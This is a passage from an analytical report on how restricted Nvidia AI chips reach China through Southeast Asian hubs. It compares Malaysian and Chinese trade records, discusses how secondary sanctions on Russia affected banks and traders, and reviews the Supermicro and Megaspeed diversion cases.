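Juniewicz calls the records "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, a weaker claim than saying that smugglers moved that amount. The figure covers whole servers, including their memory, ordinary processors and casings. The largest case in Epoch AI's database implies a maker's price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled by all routes up to the end of 2025 is 660,000, based on indictments and press reports rather than trade data.

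Smugglers' markups may account for part of the gap. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to twice the maker's price. If Malaysian export records showed the original price and Chinese import records showed the resale price, $0.6 billion of exports would appear as $1.2 billion of imports even if every server were recorded. Doubling the price accounts for 0.69 of the 1.85 log points in the gap and leaves $2.6 billion unexplained. Prices have since risen further. The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) put a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $3 million, more than double the US price.

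### Innocent causes and how to test for them

Freight and insurance cannot explain a gap this large, because they would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers themselves. Even a generous allowance of 10 per cent adds only $60 million to Malaysia's recorded exports. In the Russian case, freight and insurance strengthen the finding, because they raise the value of recorded imports and so make the value of the missing goods look smaller than it is.

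Differences in timing are nearly as easy to dismiss. Two countries can record the same shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January. Chupilkin and colleagues used annual rather than monthly figures to reduce such mismatches. A flight from Kuala Lumpur to southern China takes only a few hours, so in a two-year total, only shipments at the very beginning or end could be counted by one country and not the other. Moving the start and end dates by a month would show whether any large shipments were affected.

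Free zones are a more serious possibility. Many countries exclude goods that only pass through a port or free zone from their export figures, because the goods never enter the domestic economy. A Taiwanese server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur might therefore be missing from Malaysia's statistics, while China lists Malaysia as the place that sent it. The 30 servers seized in October had arrived from another Asian country and were in a warehouse in the airport's free trade zone. Malaysia's permit rule covers transit and free zones, and US re-export rules apply there too, so even if free zones explain a gap, the unrecorded goods could still be smuggled chips.

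Japan would be a useful comparison because servers bound for it pass through the same Malaysian free zones, but their owners have much less reason to conceal them. If Japan also recorded six times as many servers from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded sending there, the likely cause of the gap would be the free zones or some other quirk of Malaysian statistics.

Re-exports through Singapore or Hong Kong can create a gap between two countries' trade records even when everyone fills in the forms correctly. Suppose a factory in Penang sells $100 million of ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and Singapore records one to China. If China attributes the servers to Malaysia because they were made there, it will record $100 million more from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending to China, and $100 million less from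 Singapore than Singapore recorded. These differences cancel if an analyst compares the combined exports of Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong to mainland China with the mainland's combined imports from all three. Servers exported under a false description would still be missing from the export total. Matching totals also wouldn't show that the trade was legal, because controlled chips sent openly through Hong Kong may still have needed a US licence.

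In this example, the innocent cause that may be hardest to rule out is a difference in how countries record their trading partners. China's published import figures generally list the country where goods were made, while export figures list the destination known when the goods leave. Malaysia does make servers. The American manufacturer Super Micro began shipping from a new plant in Johor at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). At an illustrative $200,000 a rack, $3.2 billion is 16,000 racks, or a little over three months of production at full capacity. Local production is therefore large enough to matter, although Chinese customers would have to have bought many of these servers through other countries.

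Recording by origin can also hide smuggling. If a trader in Kuala Lumpur resells a server built in Taiwan, and the Chinese buyer declares its origin truthfully, China will record it as an import from Taiwan. The server then won't appear in the comparison between Malaysia and China, so more than $3.2 billion could have passed through Malaysia. Chinese import declarations have fields for both country of origin and country of dispatch, so repeating the comparison by country of dispatch would resolve much of this uncertainty.

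Finally, the codes are too broad. Heading 8471 covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive systems, and even the narrower 8471.50 includes ordinary servers. A broad code does not create a gap if both countries use it, but it does not show whether the missing machines contained AI chips. The average value per machine can help answer that. The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $12.1 million, or $400,000 each, and those seized in June were worth less than half as much each. An ordinary server usually costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If China's imports from Malaysia averaged several hundred thousand dollars a machine, AI servers must have made up most of their value.

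Some AI servers could be legally exported to China. Nvidia's H20 needed no US licence for China until April 2025, and according to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips before then. An H20 server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could have a high unit value and be missing from Malaysia's recorded exports to China, yet still be legal. Splitting the trade figures at April 2025 would help separate these sales from smuggling.

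A baseline from before October 2022 would test several explanations at once. Free zones and rules about origin existed then too, so if the gap opened only after the controls, these practices alone cannot have caused it. An analyst can combine the baseline with a comparison country. Suppose that the log gap with China had been 0.20 before the controls, and that the gap with Japan rose over the same years from 0.10 to 0.50. Then

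(1.85 − 0.20) − (0.50 − 0.10) = 1.25.

With these invented figures, the ratio of China's recorded imports to Malaysia's recorded exports would be about 3.5 times what we would expect from the changes in Japan's trade. The calculation follows the same logic as the Russian study. It would still not exclude legal server trade that began after 2022 and supplied only China, such as the trade in H20s.

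### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Much of the early suspicion about Malaysia came from Taiwan's export records alone. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan, where contract manufacturers build many of the world's AI servers, exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025. This was up 366 per cent from $402 million a year earlier, and up from $3.4 million in March 2023. Exports of computer parts, which include separate accelerator cards, were only $61 million, so nearly all of the growth was in complete machines.

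TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives a different total for computer exports in March, $2.4 billion, perhaps because of a revision or a different choice of codes. It also relays a social-media analysis of Taiwanese data that put Malaysia's "GPU" imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. No customs code contains only AI chips, so the "GPU" label is an interpretation.

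The size of the increase leaves little doubt that AI servers were going to Malaysia in large numbers, but it does not show that they were then sent elsewhere. Microsoft, Alibaba and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL were all building or opening data centres there, and Taiwan's export figures do not distinguish servers for those data centres from servers awaiting shipment to China. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and would have limited later purchases. To find undeclared onward shipments, an investigator would have to subtract the servers installed in Malaysia, and those it openly exported, from the servers it received.

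Research on tariff evasion shows how hard it can be to tell from rising trade with a third country whether goods are being rerouted. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) reviewed five estimates of how much trade might be reaching the United States through other countries to avoid tariffs. They ranged from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, depending on definition and method. The lowest came from Goldman Sachs, which tried to separate rerouting from other changes in trade. The White House accepted that some of the shift in trade reflected real changes in where companies produced and bought their goods.

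### Records of single shipments

Some customs data describe individual shipments. Depending on the country, a record may list the sender, the recipient, the date, the declared value and a short description of the goods, sometimes with a model number. Researchers can search these records for the names of restricted chips and follow a company's purchases and sales.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used this kind of data to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million in total. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records is roughly 240 times that total, even though it covers only Malaysia and a shorter period.

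The two figures can both be right, because they count different things. C4ADS included a shipment only if an available record explicitly mentioned a restricted chip. Its search therefore misses chips declared as "electronic components" and chips shipped from countries whose detailed records researchers cannot obtain. National totals include every server that customs officers recorded, whatever the description, but they also include legal trade and the statistical quirks described above. C4ADS considers its own count almost certainly too low. The Malaysian seizure of October 2026 supports that view, because that one consignment was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments together.

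The main advantage of shipment records over national totals is that they name companies. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese firm that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The firm's records also showed it sending similar hardware onwards. Matching what a company receives with what it sends out applies the mirror method on a small scale, and it gives export-control officers a firm they can inspect and suppliers they can warn.

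## How secondary sanctions changed what banks and traders did

A government can seldom put the owners of a foreign firm on trial for diverting goods, but it can cut the firm or its bank off from something they need. Secondary sanctions do this by penalising people, firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned target. In the trade with Russia, the most important secondary sanctions threatened banks with losing access to dollars.

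### From a threat to a refused payment

A bank in Istanbul or Dubai makes dollar payments through a correspondent account, which it holds at a bank in the United States. Without one, it can barely serve customers who trade in dollars. So when the US Treasury threatens to close such accounts over certain Russian business, the bank's compliance staff start to refuse any payment that might fall into that category. A trader who can no longer collect money from a Russian buyer has to find another channel or give up the sale, even if customs never inspects the goods.

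On 22 December 2023, President Biden threatened foreign financial institutions with sanctions in Executive Order 14114, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023). The order applies to institutions that have carried out or helped with a "significant" transaction for anyone sanctioned for working in Russian sectors such as technology, aerospace or manufacturing. It also applies to significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base, including the supply of goods that the Treasury lists. Insurers, money-transfer firms and dealers in precious metals count as financial institutions too. The Treasury can restrict or close an institution's US correspondent accounts, or freeze all its property under US jurisdiction, without warning.

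The order does not require the bank to have known what it was paying for, so a deceived bank could still lose its access to dollars, whereas a seller deceived by a customer may escape liability under the export rules. What the bank's managers knew is only one factor in whether a transaction is significant. Fernandez and Caballero (2024), in *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*, list others, including the size and frequency of the payments and any use of deception. They warn that the test could catch payments that the parties consider minor.

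In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat of secondary sanctions by redefining Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone sanctioned under the main Russia order of 2021, among them the large banks Sberbank and VTB. Before this, a foreign bank could mostly protect itself by checking what a payment was for, but now a payment from a Sberbank account was risky almost regardless of what it bought.

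The EU regards secondary sanctions as a breach of international law but has adopted measures that resemble them (Hilgenstock 2025, *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*). Since June 2023 it has been able to bar Europeans from selling certain goods to listed companies in third countries, though all member states must agree to each listing. Since July 2025 it has also been able to ban dealings with third-country banks that help Russia evade EU sanctions. In April 2026 it banned dealings with three banks in Kyrgyzstan, one in Azerbaijan, one in Laos and four "payment agents", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

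Since March 2024, European exporters have had to help enforce sanctions through their contracts. When they sell certain sensitive goods to buyers in most third countries, the contract must forbid re-export to Russia and provide a remedy if the buyer breaks the ban. This matters to a distributor who depends on repeat orders, but a newly formed company can sign the clause and dissolve before anyone sues.

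### When an intermediary stops

A simple rule captures these incentives. An intermediary stops handling restricted trade when

chance of a penalty × loss if penalised > profit from the trade.

Dividing the yearly profit from a trade by the loss from being cut off gives the break-even chance, the yearly chance of being cut off above which the trade is not worth the risk. If a hypothetical bank earns $2 million a year from Russian payments and would lose $500 million if the Treasury cut it off, its break-even chance is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 per cent a year. American officials therefore only have to convince its directors that the yearly risk is greater than one in 250.

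Suppose a shell company expects to make $1 million on a shipment and has $50,000 in the bank. Its break-even chance is 2,000 per cent. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, the company will go ahead even if its owner is certain that a penalty will follow.

If the bank faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million, its expected loss is $5 million, and it might keep serving customers who pay more than that in fees. A bank with no dollar business has less to lose and can charge less. Payments should therefore become more expensive and move towards banks that do not need dollars.

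Firms in neutral countries behaved much as the rule predicts. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of their supply chains, found that firms headquartered in sanctioning countries cut exports of restricted products to Russia, while domestic firms increased theirs. Firms that sold more to sanctioning countries complied more.

Tighter export bans can weaken the effect of penalties, because scarcity makes evasion more profitable. In the economic model in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, published by the Bank of Finland, stricter export controls increased the incentive to evade them. The incentive to re-export was strongest for high-end products, which suggests that controls on AI chips may be especially prone to evasion.

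### Transit rules and bank checks in 2023

The EU's ban of February 2023 on sending dual-use goods across Russia to other countries was one of two things already restraining the trade through Russia's neighbours before the American order. Under the ban, traders could no longer pass off dual-use goods unloaded near Moscow as bound for another country. Chupilkin and colleagues found that losses of dual-use goods in transit then fell relative to losses of unrestricted goods, though they did not stop. Losses of industrial and luxury goods did not fall in this way.

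The EU extended the ban to industrial goods in June 2023, so losses of those goods might have been expected to fall too. The remaining half-year may have been too short to affect the annual figures. But dual-use losses may also have fallen for another reason, such as the attention that banks and prosecutors were paying to weapons parts. Chupilkin and colleagues mention the growing threat of secondary sanctions as one possible influence.

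Banks were the other restraint. In a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay once documents show that the goods have shipped, and a bank in the seller's country confirms the promise. Both banks must check the customers. Traders often use these letters for some products and rarely for others. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore split product groups at the median of an index of letter-of-credit use and repeated their triple comparison on each half.

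| Extra change for restricted goods | Goods that rely more on letters of credit | Goods that rely less on them |
|---|---|---|
| Value of European exports to the three neighbours | +21% | +55% |
| Chance of any such export in a given month | +1.4 percentage points | +5.9 percentage points |
| Value of European exports to Russia | −55% | −70% |

Rerouting was weaker where banks were more involved. Demand may explain part of the difference, because direct sales to Russia fell further for goods that relied less on letters of credit, leaving more trade to replace. A second method, which gives more weight to large flows, finds that direct sales fell by almost the same amount for both groups. It still estimates that exports to the neighbours rose by an extra 28 per cent for goods that rely less on letters of credit and 6 per cent for the others, but the difference between those estimates is less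 statistically certain. The index describes how traders usually pay for a product and does not show whether a bank refused a particular shipment.

The data end in December 2023, so Executive Order 14114 explains almost none of this result. Banks' ordinary checks, backed by the fear of fines, seem to have had some effect before the order. But the checks have a weakness, which the sanctions lawyer Dj Wolff explained in GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs*. When a European firm sells to a company in a country without sanctions, neither the buyer nor the destination triggers the bank's filters. Many of the countries with a diversion risk are also busy trading centres, so reviewing every payment to them by hand would delay a sizeable share of world trade.

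### What changed after December 2023

A bank that cannot tell lawful payments from unlawful ones, and could be ruined by one mistake, may refuse all Russian business. Turkish banks came close to this when they cut ties with Russian banks and closed Russian companies' accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*. In January 2024, Turkish exports of electronics and electrical equipment to Russia were 48.8 per cent lower than a year earlier, and machinery exports were 23.9 per cent lower. Exports of fresh fruit and vegetables fell by 20.4 per cent, which suggests that banks were also blocking harmless trade.

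The fall lasted at least until the summer. Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024) put Turkey's total exports to Russia in the first half of 2024 at $4.16 billion, down 28.3 per cent on a year earlier. The order cannot account for all of the decline in sensitive goods. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the start of that decline to 2023, when the United States was already sanctioning Turkish suppliers one by one. The timing is closer in India's case, where sales collapsed in September 2024, straight after a reported American warning to Indian banks.

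The evidence for the UAE is thin. Wally Adeyemo, then the deputy US Treasury secretary, said that less money was flowing to Russia through Turkey, Kazakhstan and the UAE, The Kyiv Independent reported. But he was defending his own department's policy, and nobody can check the claim without product-level figures from the UAE. His account of how banks reasoned is more useful. According to ThePrint, he said that chief executives of large banks asked the Treasury for meetings to find out how to keep their access to dollars. Their Russian business was tiny compared with their dollar business.

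Some Chinese banks also cut back their business with Russia. In February 2024, Chouzhou Commercial Bank was reported to be closing its Russian and Belarusian business, and Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, in *Russia's weak spot*, cite Russian reports that several others had stopped working with Russia. The order may have disrupted particular channels, but Russia's total imports in the first eight months of 2024 were only about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

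Oil tankers offer a better test of whether the dollar made the difference. By late October 2025 the EU had sanctioned 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the United States 215. Only 152 ships were on all three lists, so analysts could compare the effects of the different listings. Hilgenstock reports that American listings had a stronger effect because ports, insurers and buyers that handled the ships risked American penalties, a threat that European and British listings did not carry.

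Hilgenstock ranks the order among the most effective measures against Russia and argues that the threat alone was enough, but was mistaken in writing in 2025 that there had been no enforcement in almost two years. The Treasury had sanctioned Keremet Bank, in Kyrgyzstan, that January, in what the law firm Crowell & Moring identified as the first use of the order's powers. According to Orda's *US Sanctions Kyrgyzstan's Keremet Bank*, American officials alleged that Keremet had been working since mid-2024 with Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank that supports the defence industry. If so, Keremet took up this business about six months after the order, as banks with more to lose were leaving it.

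### New channels and higher prices

Payments also moved to other intermediaries. A payment agent takes a Russian importer's money and pays the supplier from an account elsewhere, so the supplier's bank may never see a Russian name. In January 2025 the Treasury also sanctioned participants in a scheme between Russian and Chinese parties to pay for sensitive goods, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). The Wire reported that Kyrgyzstan had become a financial centre for this trade as well as a place to ship goods through, and that Russia was making significant use of cryptocurrency.

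The goods also took new routes. CSIS found that sensitive exports from India, and later from other countries, rose as Turkey's fell, and that declines in trade through these countries only loosely matched the dates of specific sanctions. It concluded that each round of penalties displaced trade rather than stopping it. China and Hong Kong supplied most of the replacement goods, and by CSIS's count Russia's total imports of sensitive goods largely recovered within a year. Risinger and Hilgenstock are more optimistic about the controls, having found that imports of high-priority goods more than halved. But the KSE Institute has since warned that official data may understate these imports.

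Pressure on banks in countries such as Turkey can have only a limited effect, because it cannot stop Chinese factories from selling their own products to Russia for renminbi. In 2023, according to Hilgenstock, Chinese-made substitutes accounted for 59.7 per cent of Russia's imports of high-priority goods. Another 14.2 per cent were goods made in coalition countries and resold through third countries, and 24.9 per cent were goods that coalition companies had made elsewhere.

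The penalties probably raised Russia's costs, but it is hard to say by how much. In a price series compiled by Hilgenstock and Risinger, the premium that Russia paid China for high-priority goods had already doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales grew rapidly, and it did not rise immediately after the order. The series does not support Hilgenstock's earlier view that the order had likely driven prices up dramatically. Customs prices can miss part of the cost, though, because a Russian buyer may pay an agent's commission separately.

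From 2021 to 2024, the average price of controlled goods rose by 75 per cent across 14 supplier countries, while other goods cost Russia no more than before, according to a study by Korhonen and Simola reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 per cent in dollars but fell by 13 per cent in volume, so each unit cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0). The researchers suggested that stricter compliance may have let exporters demand higher markups, but the figures do not separate the effect of bank penalties from that of the export bans.

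The evidence that secondary sanctions rerouted trade is stronger than the evidence that they lastingly reduced it. Trade through Turkey and India fell sharply at times, but much of it moved elsewhere at a higher price.

The pressure on banks also weakened. The Trump administration imposed its first direct sanctions on Russia only in October 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, so banks had less reason to expect a penalty that year. The legal threat remained, since the president renewed the underlying emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). But a Washington research group found that flows of priority goods through Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had risen significantly in 2025, according to The Odessa Journal. The EU's action against three Kyrgyz banks in April 2026 suggests that the payment business there continued after the penalty on Keremet.

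### What a hub government stands to lose

Governments can make a bank's or trader's choice easier or harder. The political scientist Bryan Early argued in *Busted Sanctions* (2015) that third countries undermine sanctions either for profit or for political reasons. When the motive is profit, companies trade with the target and their government lets them. These countries are often open economies on good terms with the United States, as the UAE was when Dubai's traders supplied Iran. When the motive is political, the government supports the target at its own expense, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Penalties should work better on governments that allow the trade for profit, because penalties make it less profitable.

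Turkey fits the profit model. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Türkiye-Russia Trade Declines Amid Western Sanctions*, its government wanted to keep access to the American financial system and was seeking closer military ties with Washington. It went along with American demands to cut exports of chips and navigation equipment to Russia.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why the United States can make such demands. It showed that global networks often depend on a few central points, and that a state with legal authority over one can monitor the traffic or shut others out. Dollar payments give the United States both powers. European firms left Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, even though EU law forbade them to comply. The payment channel that European governments built to avoid the dollar handled only a few transactions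 and closed in 2023. A small hub would find it even harder to protect its banks. But frequent threats also encourage banks to arrange payments in other currencies. China's cross-border payment system now handles more than $100 billion a day, according to CSIS.

Advanced chips have central points too, in American design and chipmaking tools, so Washington can threaten a hub's chip supply as well as its dollars. The decision rule needs two changes before it fits a government. Policing has its own costs, including retaliation by the target. It also brings a benefit only if it makes a penalty less likely. A government should therefore police diversion when

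(chance of penalty without policing − chance with policing) × loss > lost profit + cost of policing + expected retaliation.

Suppose a host country would lose $20 billion of data-centre investment and chip supply if Washington cut it off. Policing diversion would cost the country $1 billion: $200 million in lost earnings from diversion, $100 million for inspections, and an expected $700 million in lost trade and investment from China. Policing is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a cut-off by more than 5 percentage points. But it might hardly lower the chance at all if Washington would punish the country whenever any smuggling came to light. Penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which Washington has begun to threaten, therefore work only if a country that makes an effort can expect to escape them.

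The Russian precedent is least useful as a guide to retaliation. Russia had limited means of punishing Turkey or the UAE for obeying Washington, but China is the largest trading partner of most of Southeast Asia. The profits can also outweigh a distant threat of sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that Kyrgyzstan's additional imports in 2022, including those from China and Turkey, were equivalent to as much as 90 per cent of its GDP on an annual basis, though the country kept only the middlemen's share. In April 2026 the EU took action against the country as a whole, using its "anti-circumvention tool" for the first time to stop certain European machine tools and telecommunications equipment from reaching Russia through Kyrgyzstan, according to KPMG (2026).

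### Chip brokers and data-centre lenders

Executive Order 14114 covers only Russia, so it gives the Treasury no power over a bank that finances chips bound for China. Even a similar order for chips would have little direct effect on brokers. A broker who sells servers to a buyer in Shenzhen can take payment in renminbi through a Chinese bank that does little business in dollars. The threat of sanctions would matter more to China's largest banks, but they know that cutting one of them off from the dollar system would also disrupt American trade and finance.

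Brokers are more exposed when they buy, because suppliers of Nvidia servers usually want dollars. The broker, or a company further up the chain, generally has to pay through a bank that needs to keep its American accounts. That bank sees a local company buying legal equipment from a reputable seller, which is the problem Wolff described. It would do better to look for recently formed companies with no data centre that spend millions on servers soon after receiving money from China or Hong Kong. A bank can review those customers one by one because they are far fewer than importers of bearings or laptops.

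Fining the broker's company would achieve much less. At the grey-market price that The Star reported for a B300 server, the gross margin is at least $1.5 million. If the company has assets of $150,000, its break-even chance is 1,000 per cent, so even the certainty of losing those assets would not outweigh the margin. Its owners can also dissolve it and form another. The threat of prison changes the calculation only for owners who live in or travel to places where the police will arrest them.

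Data-centre owners should be much easier to deter, because they cannot dissolve the company and take the building, power connection and cooling plant with them. A hypothetical owner who makes $20 million a year from a forbidden customer, and would lose $600 million if supplies of new chips and spare parts were cut off, should turn the customer away once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 3.3 per cent.

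A data-centre lender may have an even stronger incentive to prevent diversion. It earns the agreed interest whether or not the owner diverts chips, so it shares the possible loss but usually none of the extra profit. It can also demand inspections and the right to call in the loan, and it has years in which to use them, whereas a trade-finance bank sees a few documents for one shipment. The incentive holds as long as the project can repay its debt without the forbidden business. If a Chinese tenant's rent covers most of the repayments, the lender has a reason not to check too closely who is using the chips.

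## How controlled chips leave hubs for China, and how many

Brokers and data-centre owners come late in a chain of sales that begins with the chip's designer. One dishonest company in the chain is enough to smuggle chips, because the companies before it may believe they are making an ordinary sale.

### From designer to end user

Nvidia designs the chips and pays TSMC to make them. A manufacturer such as Supermicro, Dell or Gigabyte builds them into servers, which it sells directly or through a distributor. The buyer in the hub may be a cloud company with its own data centre, or a shell company with little more than an address and a bank account. If this buyer diverts the servers, a broker usually finds the customer in China, which may be a technology company, a university or a manufacturer.

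Most public cases concern the buyer in the hub. In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that a fake property company in Tampa helped send 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, as Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). American agents stopped two more attempts, one involving 50 H200s.

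Sellers and distributors sometimes catch a false buyer themselves. In a case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million through sham customers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks blocked the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

Brokers appear mainly in press investigations. Epoch AI lists one, known only as William, who arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation, but this apparently did not stop the deal.

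End users' purchases sometimes appear in public records. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

The two largest cases concern other parts of the chain. The accused in one include a founder of a server maker, and the buyer in the other was a cloud company with real data centres.

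### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others connected with the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. According to the prosecutors, the buyer had no room to store or use so many servers, and most went on to China through brokers who worked closely with the defendants. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, adds that some servers passed through Supermicro's office in Taiwan and that the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself.

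The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought, and prosecutors have not said that all of it reached China. According to Epoch AI, they quantified arrivals only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly arrived. (FDD gives $150 million for the same two months, probably because someone swapped the digits.) The full $2.5 billion corresponds to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 29,000.

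Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove Liaw's part in it or the total amount. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

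On 8 December 2026 prosecutors also charged Shuwei Shao with joining the conspiracy. They now allege that part of the diversion was "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026), which connects two cases that had seemed separate.

### The missing Megaspeed chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded the present business in 2023. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

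Suspicion of Megaspeed began because about 50,000 of its Nvidia processors were unaccounted for. According to customs data, it imported at least 136,000, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the 50,000 seem to be Blackwells, the generation after the H100, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The chips missing from the catalogue were not necessarily smuggled. The two counts come from different sources and may not cover the same dates. Some chips could have been in a warehouse, at a site Nvidia had not catalogued, or with another company that had bought them legally. But a cloud company earns nothing from chips in storage, and the missing chips were worth about $1.7 billion and losing value. If so many were in lawful use elsewhere, Megaspeed should be able to show where.

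Megaspeed's ownership also matters, because its purchases would have needed a licence if it had a Chinese parent company, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

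The two departments published this account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 to answer what they called inaccurate reporting. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The transfer to the Justice Department could explain why Commerce's own work stopped, but the statement did not mention the lawyer.

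By then the affair had reached the top of Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, as Stan reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, but no court has tested that suspicion.

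The relationship matters to chip diversion if it made Nvidia less careful with a large customer, and no public evidence shows that it did. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, Huang (2026) denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he told senators at the hearing he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had earlier dismissed such reports as "tall tales".

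On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any licence they seek. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, too late to prevent the purchases in question.

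Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It said in November that it was investigating its own export practices, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The December indictment charges three people but not the company, and no court has found that any of the missing chips went to China.

### A rack in Shanghai

Late in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Chinese financing records listed a GB300 NVL72, a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's advanced chips, as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Another record listed a GB200 server in the same building.

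Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, used the serial numbers to trace the equipment to shipments it had made under an export licence to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai (Faisal, 2026, *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai*). It believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments.

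A serial number is better evidence than a shortfall between two counts, because it links a specific machine to both its declared destination and the place it actually went. But it does not show who moved the machine. Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack, described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). The rack is also a tiny part of the total. If its 72 chips perform like B200s, they amount to about 165 H100-equivalents.

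The loan suggests that smuggled chips have a recognised value in China. At the recent grey-market price of about $3 million for eight B300s, 72 similar chips would be worth about $27 million. The loan would then be about half the value of the collateral, as it might be for any industrial machine.

### Epoch AI's estimate

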